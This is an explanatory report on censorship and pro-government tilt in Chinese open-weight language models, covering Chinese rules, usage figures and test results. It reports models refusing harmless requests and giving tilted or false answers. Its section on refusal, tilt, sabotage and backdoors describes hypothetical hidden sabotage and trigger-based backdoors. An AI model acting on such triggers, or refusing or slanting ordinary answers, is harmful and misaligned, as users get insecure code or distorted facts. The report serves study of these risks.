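# Visible ideological alignment and hidden sabotage in Chinese open-weight AI models

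## What does it mean for a state to influence people through an open model?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies such as Alibaba (with its Qwen models), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading publishers of open-weight language models. Chinese rules require their public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and researchers who test their models find both refusals on sensitive subjects and answers that favour the Chinese government's account. Foreign governments and companies that use the models also worry that somebody may have planted harmful behaviour in them that no test has yet found.

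One argument is that a state has less reason to hide sabotage in its companies' models if it can openly shape how those models respond to political questions. Open influence has little downside for the state, since the companies must follow its rules at home anyway, whereas they could lose their customers abroad if sabotage were discovered.

The claim can mean that visible influence is more likely than sabotage or, more strongly, that visible influence makes sabotage unnecessary. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a model has a political tilt at 95% and the chance that it carries sabotage at 5%. The weaker version is then true, but 5% may still be far too high for a finance ministry that wants the model to write code for its payment system. The stronger version would reassure the ministry somewhat, because evidence of tilt would be a reason to lower the 5% estimate. But that version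 holds only if tilt and sabotage serve the same aims, and a slanted answer about Taiwan does not give anyone access to a computer network.

"Influence" also needs defining, because the state does not build these models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits government support with a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open-weight models, though not the only one. The companies also have commercial motives. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that US export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power, and that publishing the weights lets other firms run the models on their own machines. The decision to publish is therefore weak evidence of a plan to persuade foreigners. State influence here means any change in what a model's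 users read that is caused by the state's demands on the developer, whichever audience the state had in mind.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages, and only some of them leave a mark on the file that people download.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that does well on this measure roughly matches the frequencies in its text. If nine in ten passages about an event repeat an official account, the model will tend to repeat that account too without further training. A corpus with a lot of state media and little dissident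 writing is enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, typically by showing it example conversations and then rewarding the answers that a grader prefers. The same procedure can teach the model to decline a topic or to prefer one wording over another. Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the weights, so every copy of the model includes what it learned in both stages.

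The remaining layers are outside the weights. A company that runs a hosted service, meaning a chatbot or programming interface on its own servers, can put standing instructions before each user's message and screen both the messages and the model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes such a screen. After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven standards, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the answer. Most of the standards concern matters such as violence, fraud and privacy, but one requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

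The paper also measures the screen's effect. On 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, the bare model refused 5.6% of the time and the screened service refused 27.3% of the time. Unsafe answers fell from 25.2% to 8.5% with the screen. The questions cover discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, but not politics, so these figures don't measure political censorship. They do show that testing a company's chatbot can give a very different refusal rate from testing its published weights, even when both are nominally the same model.

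Journalists saw the political version of this in January 2025. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek's chatbot writing paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang, then replacing them with a stock message suggesting another subject. The censorship was far less consistent in small versions of the model running on a user's own computer. However, those versions differed in two ways, because they were distilled (separate models that DeepSeek had trained on the large model's outputs) and they ran without the company's filter. WIRED (2025) made a better-controlled comparison by testing R1 in DeepSeek's app, on servers run by the American hosting company Together AI, and on WIRED's own computer. The most straightforward censorship disappeared outside the app. Other biases remained because training had put them in the model, and these are harder to remove.

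American open-weight models also lose the safeguards of the hosted product when they are downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products, and that OpenAI can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. A state that wants to steer opinion faces the same limit. It can have a hosted chatbot's answers about a new dispute changed within hours, but a copy of the weights on a server in Jakarta will keep the positions it had when it was downloaded unless its owner retrains it.

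Open-weight releases also leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious because "we might not know what's in there." Anyone who holds the weights can put any question to the model as often as they like, with no company watching. But they cannot read the billions of numbers as a list of rules, or look up why the model gives a particular answer. Having the weights therefore helps people study behaviour that shows up under ordinary questions, but helps much less with behaviour that somebody designed to stay hidden.

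### Refusal, tilt, sabotage and backdoors

A refusal is a response that declines to answer the question. For example, a student who asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 might get a polite reply that it cannot discuss this and an offer to help with mathematics.

Narrative tilt occurs when a model answers a question but favours a government's account through framing, omission or false statements. Suppose the same student asks why Taiwan and mainland China have separate governments. The model replies that Taiwan has always belonged to China and that people on both sides long for reunification, and leaves out the civil war, Taiwan's elections and all opinion polls.

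Visible alignment is political behaviour that training has put into a model and that ordinary questions reveal. It consists of refusals and tilted answers. This behaviour is visible to a tester, who can ask a plain question and compare the answer with other accounts, but a user may not notice it. A student who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but a tilted answer on Taiwan looks like a competent summary. Tilted answers are therefore presumably more useful for persuasion, and a test that counts only refusals will miss them.

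Hidden sabotage is harmful behaviour that somebody has deliberately placed in a model and meant to escape testing. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant might use a random-number generator that an attacker can predict in about one of every five hundred encryption programs it writes. The programs would still run correctly. A reviewer who noticed the flaw would take it for an ordinary mistake, and a tester who sampled fifty programs would most likely find no flawed ones. If the same flaw came from a large amount of bad code in the training text, the customer would be no safer, but it would not be sabotage because nobody intended it.

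A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition is present. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* in its glossary as one that makes a model behave as the attacker has chosen when an input follows a particular pattern. The coding assistant would have a backdoor if it wrote secure encryption for everyone except users whose prompt contained the name of a certain electricity company. Testers who did not think to include that name could run a million prompts without finding the backdoor.

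A backdoor is one way to deliver sabotage, but the example of the random flaw shows that sabotage does not require one. A backdoor can also deliver propaganda. For example, a model might treat an election evenly in every test and favour one candidate only when a prompt arrives in a certain language during the final week of the campaign. The argument that open influence replaces sabotage tends to rely on political influence being open and security threats being hidden, but the propaganda in this example is hidden.

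### How widely people use the models

How many people this could affect depends on how widely the models are adopted, which outsiders can measure only crudely. Most published figures are for downloads and derivatives (new models made by adapting existing ones) on Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share open models.

Alibaba made the largest claim, saying in August 2026 that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). TNW pointed out in *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* that Hugging Face's own report, published a day earlier, gave lower numbers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a narrower count, which covers about 1,500 mainline text-generating models. The newest figure is in Hugging Face's autumn report of 30 November, which the Chinese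 news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

| Who counted | Period or date | Qwen downloads | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, in Rai | six months to August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, in TNW | 2026, up to August | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million | no total |
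| Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | end of November 2026 | no figure | over 170,000 |

Alibaba's download figure is nearly 50% higher than Hugging Face's. Some of the gap may come from ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution site, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count. The number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Qwen ranks first on all of these counts. Rai reports 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in the first seven months of 2026.

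Download counts don't measure how many people use Qwen. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts every web request for certain files, by default a small configuration file, and that it collects no information from the user. A program that only checks whether the file has changed adds one to the total. Lambert and Brand warn that bots, automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate the counts, above all for small models. For example, a test server that fetches a model 200 times a day adds 6,000 downloads a month, even if nobody reads the model's output. They also describe the opposite error, in which a large deployment counts as a single download because its operator copies the weights only once. A bank could run a chatbot for two million customers from one such copy.

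Many downloads are also for tasks unrelated to politics. According to Hugging Face's summer report, covered by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on the platform among models of known size. Those above 100 billion parameters account for 1%. These figures cover developers from every country, and the shares for Chinese models alone may differ. Hugging Face notes that models with a few hundred million parameters are often used for search, tagging and document processing. A model used to sort invoices, for example, would rarely need to generate text about Xinjiang or other political topics.

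Derivatives and traffic are somewhat better guides, since both require someone to do something with the model. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. In January they accounted for 72.7% of the text that the leading open models handled on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. However, OpenRouter's customers are not representative of the public.

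There is less evidence about where the developers who build on Chinese models are. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports on a study by the South Korean think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. The study found that 49.3% of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 1.2% of new releases in 2023. Global Times has an obvious interest in the story, but the numbers come from the think tank, and the Korean press reported them first.

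Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. Some were fine-tuned versions, whose makers may have changed how they answer. Others were copies compressed or converted for particular chips, which takes little or no new training, so they should answer much as the original does. Someone using such a copy released under an American company's name may not know where the model came from.

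## What do Chinese rules require, and do they cover weights published for download?

China's content rules for AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and they do not mention publishing weights for foreigners to download. They still affect those weights, because a company must test how its model answers political questions before opening a chatbot in China, and once a model passes, it is convenient to publish the same one abroad.

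### Who has to uphold core socialist values

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main regulation with six other agencies in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bans incitement to subversion or separatism, anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".

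Many countries ban incitement to terrorism, but a ban on harming the nation's image is less common and much harder to apply, because the Measures don't define such harm. If a student asks a model how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, an accurate answer might offend an official, and the developer can't know in advance whether it will. The ban's breadth fits the goal of information control, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified as central to China's AI regulations, including the draft of the Measures.

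The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so Article 4 does not apply to a laboratory whose only users are in Brazil. Access through a programming interface counts as a service under Article 22. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies under Article 20, and they can take "technical measures" against it, such as blocking.

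Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a safety assessment and complete a filing with the CAC. That description plainly fits a general chatbot.

A provider's duties continue after the filing. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Further training changes the weights, so these corrections can also reach open models. If officials object in March to an answer about Tibet, the company may retrain the model, and the weights it publishes in June may give users abroad the corrected answer too. A provider that refuses to make corrections risks an order to suspend its service.

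### How the standard turns the duty into tests

Engineers cannot measure whether a model upholds core socialist values, so GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, supplies lists and pass marks. The numbers below come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organisations that drafted the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to file.

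The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and follow Article 4 closely. Nine concern discrimination, and the other fourteen cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate medical information. The company tests its training data and its model's answers and refusals against this list.

| What the company tests | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
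| Each data source, before and after collection | none | random, no size given | at most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | none | at least 4,000 items per type of data | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | none | at least 10% of the data | at least 98% clean |
| Answers, by hand | at least 2,000 questions | at least 1,000 | at least 90% free of the listed risks |
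| Answers, by software | the same bank | at least 1,000 | at least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

Screening sources can remove a lot of harmless text, because a source may be an entire website. If a company samples 1,000 articles from an overseas Chinese-language newspaper and finds listed content in 80 of them (8%), the newspaper fails and the company may not collect any of it, even its football reports. Excluding such newspapers can bias the model before anyone fine-tunes it on politics. The standard allows foreign data but requires the company to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, without giving a ratio.

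The company then filters everything it has collected, using keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. Its keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company must update the list every week. It also uses keywords, among other tools, to check what users type into the chatbot.

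The company also tests the model's answers. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, refreshes it monthly, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing, so DeepSeek's hosted filter, which retracts an answer after the model has written it, would not help the model pass. A standing instruction placed before the user's message might help, since it changes what the model writes. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one way to comply. It therefore encourages companies to build political behaviour into the weights, though some of that behaviour could still depend on instructions that a downloader never receives.

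The question banks must also cover every language the service supports. A Chinese chatbot that works in English must pass with English questions too, so domestic rules alone give its developer a reason to train the model's English answers.

The two refusal tests stop a company from simply making its model avoid politics. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from one bank, which might include a request for a leaflet urging Tibet to secede. But it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 from the other bank, which covers China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A question about how China chooses its president would probably belong there, and the model has to answer it without harming the nation's image. The obvious solution is to train the model to give an acceptable account, so the standard favours narrative tilt over refusal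 for ordinary questions about China.

A model could give a forbidden answer to every question on the three most political risks (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism) and still pass the answer test, but it would fail the refusal test. The company needs only 50 questions on each risk in its answer bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 75 on the three combined. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 75 and clean answers to the rest would score 92.5% and pass. In the refusal test, the same three risks make up at least 60 of the 500 questions, or about 36 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 36 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 88%, which is too low to pass.

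Companies can write more political questions than the minimum, and outsiders don't know how many they write. Foreigners can therefore infer little from a pass about how a model will respond to their own questions. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What changed from the 2024 document

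Most of these numbers are older than the standard. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that companies used for their filings, already had the 5% source limit, the same minimum question bank sizes and the same pass marks (translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, 2024). A company could run the assessment itself or hire someone else, but its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign an in-house report.

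Several of the 2024 requirements are missing from the new standard:

- A company building on somebody else's foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) had to choose one that its developer had filed.
- Companies could not train on information that China blocks under its internet rules.
- They had to guide the model towards "positive" content during conversations.
- They had to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set the number themselves.

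The rule on foundation models gave developers of open models a reason to file, because Chinese start-ups could build public services only on filed models. Removing it may matter less than it seems, since officials can still ask about the underlying model during a filing.

The new standard also merges the separate keyword and classifier tests of a model's answers into a single software test. It moves the list of risks from a binding appendix to one labelled "for reference". Most of the numbers in the table are in a second appendix with the same label, and only the 5% source limit and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text.

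The new requirements include testing in every language a model supports. For models that run on a user's own device, the provider must also install a security module that checks the output against a keyword list and updates the list whenever the device is online. Weights downloaded from Hugging Face don't include such a module.

Providers must now also inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. The assessor checks for a detection method and records of its use, but the standard doesn't specify which method or how well it must work. It is much more precise about political answers. The rule suggests that Chinese regulators regard backdoors as a real danger to users in China, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the models Chinese companies publish abroad have them.

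### Is a company free to publish its weights?

China has no comprehensive AI law that might settle the question. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. A new statutory article on AI sets out general aims but no detailed duties.

Open publication has continued largely because the government has allowed it. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. He infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

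In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

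He doubts that fear of dissent would cause a crackdown. Chinese internet users already face identity checks and surveillance, the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, and the models have some political discipline "built into the weights themselves at release". He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

A later proposal fits this view. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The examples officials gave concern hacking. The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities.

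The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exemption covers existing releases but not models that are still only on their developers' servers. For new releases, the ministry proposes automatic licences for companies open-sourcing listed AI technology, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Companies would then be able to release the technology almost as soon as they declared it.

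Under the draft, installing a restricted model on servers outside China would count as an export, though licensing would be easier if the servers belong to the company's own cloud. Letting foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of transfers. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

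Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad, before making them. They must give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry said it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against their risks.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with state television and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had completed the registration needed to open-source and license recent and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). At least one large developer therefore treats publishing weights as something that can require registration.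 But the main details companies must register do not include how a model answers political questions.

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final list had appeared by 5 December 2026. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so.

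### One company, one model

Suppose a company in Chengdu trains a language model, uses it to run a chatbot for the Chinese public, and posts the weights on Hugging Face. The company also sells access to customers in Europe, and a bank in Frankfurt licenses the model to run on its own servers. A start-up in Wuhan downloads the weights and builds a homework assistant for Chinese schoolchildren.

| Act | Duties under the Interim Measures | Duties under the export rules |
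|---|---|---|
| Training the model for internal use | none | none |
| Opening the chatbot in China | Article 4, safety assessment, filing, later corrections | none |
| Posting the weights on Hugging Face | none stated | registration if the model contains listed technology; an automatic licence under the draft |
| Serving Europeans through a website or programming interface | none | none under the draft |
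| Licensing the model to the Frankfurt bank | none | registration if the model contains listed technology; a licence under the draft |
| Opening the homework assistant in Wuhan | the start-up becomes a provider with its own duties | none |

The third row is the least certain. Article 22 defines providers as those who offer services through programming interfaces "and other means". The CAC could argue that these words cover weights that people in China can download, but the Measures don't specify this. As the Measures are worded, the company could give its Chinese chatbot political training and publish a different version abroad.

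The company could make that version fairly cheaply by copying the model before the political fine-tuning and training the copy separately. Both versions would still share a pretraining corpus that the company had filtered for the Chinese market. Avoiding this would require pretraining a second model from scratch, which is far more expensive. Either way, the company would have to maintain two products. To improve the model's coding skills, for example, it would need to fine-tune and test both versions, and a fault might appear in only one.

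Releasing a separate foreign version would also be politically risky for the company. People in China could obtain it, and a newspaper could print its answer about Tiananmen Square under the company's name. The CAC might have no rule to cite against the release, but it supervises the company's domestic business, and few managers would want to test how officials would react. Most foreign customers would gain little from a separate version if they use the model to write code or sort invoices. The company's decision could change if large foreign buyers demanded a model without political training and were willing to pay for it.

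These incentives make companies more likely to release a single model, although they don't prove that any particular company did so for these reasons. If a company publishes the same model in China and abroad, foreign users will get a model with the same political training, even if nobody meant to influence them.

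## How much censorship and narrative tilt has been measured in released Chinese models?

Researchers keep finding political censorship and pro-government tilt in Chinese models, usually more in Chinese than in English. Published figures range from 1.9% to 87% of answers, depending heavily on what researchers ask and what they count. Newer models tend to refuse less often than older ones and to give tilted answers instead.

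### How testers measure it

A model's measured refusal rate depends on which questions it is asked. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) drew its 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) used 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives censored Chinese articles. Both lists concentrate on subjects that censors care about, so a model that refuses 36% of such questions will refuse far fewer of the questions that people ordinarily ask about China. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a complete copy of Wikipedia instead,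 which can turn up sensitive subjects that nobody thought to list.

Refusals are the simplest thing to count. Pan and Xu looked for answers within a 100-character limit that contained phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Their method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time. But a list of phrases cannot detect tilt, because a tilted answer contains no apology. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar list on models that describe images. The list caught 73% of the refusals and 4.6% of the tilted answers.

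Testers can also check answers against known facts. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and was arrested. This method catches inventions and gross omissions, but an answer that gives the key facts followed by a long official justification would pass.

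The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directly. Its CCP alignment score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Suppose the question is why Taiwan and mainland China have separate governments, and the graders have four talking points for it:

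- Taiwan has always belonged to China.
- People on both sides long for reunification.
- Foreign powers cause the tension.
- Taiwan's elections have no legal standing.

If a model repeats the first point but otherwise describes the civil war and the elections accurately, it agrees with one of the four points, so its answer scores 25%. If it then agrees with none of the points on a second question and half of them on a third, its overall score is the average, (25% + 0% + 50%) / 3 = 25%.

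A model could also score 25% by reciting the whole official account on a quarter of the questions and answering the rest fairly, which users would experience very differently. The score also depends on how many talking points are on the list. If the graders added four more about Taiwan and the model's answer included none of them, the same answer would score 12.5%. A bare refusal contains no talking points, so it would score zero under this definition unless the graders had a separate rule for refusals.

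Refusals cause a similar problem in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a comparison published by the testing company Vals AI. Its scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and readers can choose among three ways to count refusals. A model that gives four pro-China answers, two critical ones and four refusals would score 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.6 if they count as +1, and 0.33 if they are excluded. Ozerov also counts an answer as pro-China if it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so an accurate sentence about falling poverty might raise a model's score.

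Most teams use an AI model to grade answers because few can read thousands of them. Yang and colleagues checked their graders unusually carefully. Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labelled all 21,708 answers in the study, and three human experts labelled 200 of them. A majority of the experts agreed with 86% of Claude's tilt labels, but Claude found only 44% of the answers that the experts called tilted. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 95% and 46%. If the sample is typical, the real rate of tilt is about twice the measured one, and Claude's overall figure of 10.9% would rise to 21% (10.9 × 0.86 / 0.44). The experts also often disagreed with one another about tilt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.39 for tilt, compared with 0.97 for refusals.

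Testers need to distinguish political censorship from ordinary caution, since many models, Chinese or not, would hesitate to help somebody plan an illegal march. Pan and Xu therefore included 30 less sensitive questions about China. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these than on the sensitive questions, whereas general caution or weaker technology would have produced a similar gap on both. Qiu and colleagues used 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks. These topics can't show whether a model reacts to political sensitivity or to Chinese news in general.

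Matched pairs of requests measure bias more precisely. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) tested small models that decide which requests an AI system should block, using 496 pairs of comparable requests, one about China and the other about somewhere else. The pairs help distinguish political training from general overcaution, because an overcautious model would restrict both requests, while a politically trained one would restrict the request about China more. Leybovich's employer, Hirundo, sells modified models that reduce this bias, so it benefits when the bias looks large.

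### What the US government found

CAISI's first results, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives". Readers can't tell from the ratio alone how often the models did this, since 4% against 1% and 40% against 10% would both produce it. CAISI was not a disinterested tester, as its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying the report makes clear that "American AI dominates".

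In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released the month before. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A buyer who tested Kimi only in English would have seen about a quarter of the tilt that a Chinese-speaking user would see.

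These scores cannot be compared with September's, because CAISI had expanded both the questions and the list of narratives. As the Taiwan example shows, a longer list can raise or lower a score without any change in the model. CAISI doesn't say in its summaries whether its testers ran the published weights themselves or used a hosted service.

The agency has since published two evaluations of stronger Chinese models, neither of which gives a censorship score. The first (CAISI, 2026), run in April and published in May, measures DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities in areas such as software engineering and mathematics and compares its cost with an American model's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Newer political measurements come from academics and companies.

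### Tests of hosted services

Pan and Xu sent their questions to nine models through APIs, which bypass the companies' chatbot apps but may not bypass the filters on their servers. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

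BaiChuan refused most often, but only 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%. Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out its subject. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model may invent such things because its training text contained little about the person. Censorship could still be the underlying reason if it kept him out of that text.

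Harmless questions can also set off a refusal. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

The study describes early Chinese chatbots better than current ones. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and only two of the nine models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from 2025. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the others to refuse more, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown the cause.

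In February and March 2025, Qiu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, through DeepSeek's own interface, to comment in Chinese on each of their 646 topics. R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, so they could compare the two. R1 gave no answer for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words, so a count of refusals would have missed them.

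They then passed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's own. R1's answers lacked words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" more often than V3's did. On broad themes, R1's answers also used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which are frequent in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper. The greater use of these two words is weaker evidence, since they are common in all kinds of Chinese writing. V3 may also share R1's tilt, in which case the comparison would miss whatever both models leave out. An answer also passes the keyword test if it names the topic and then recites the official position.

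The results don't show how much of this behavior comes from R1's weights. DeepSeek's interface rejected four of the 12 unanswered prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk", so those four rejections came from the service, not the model.

Consumer chatbots can be even stricter. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that a service may delete a whole conversation or suspend an account, which their figures do not cover. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested three of China's main chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, and one suggested changing the subject. This kind of test is the least informative for someone deciding whether to download a model, because the chatbot's filter stays on the company's servers.

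### Tests of published weights

Yang and colleagues tested the downloadable versions of nine open-weight models that accept images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 images on ten political subjects, including the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and asked for a description in Chinese or English. In a separate test, they named the subject in text instead of showing an image.

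Claude labeled answers as tilted in 12.9% of trials for the Chinese models and 4.0% for the two foreign models. By GPT-5.5's labels, the Chinese models' rate was only 1.6 times the foreign models' rate. With so few foreign models, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was wider, in percentage points, on sensitive images. On 155 of these, the Chinese models tilted 18.4% of the time and the foreign ones 5.9%, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% on 45 milder images, such as the official portrait of Mao.

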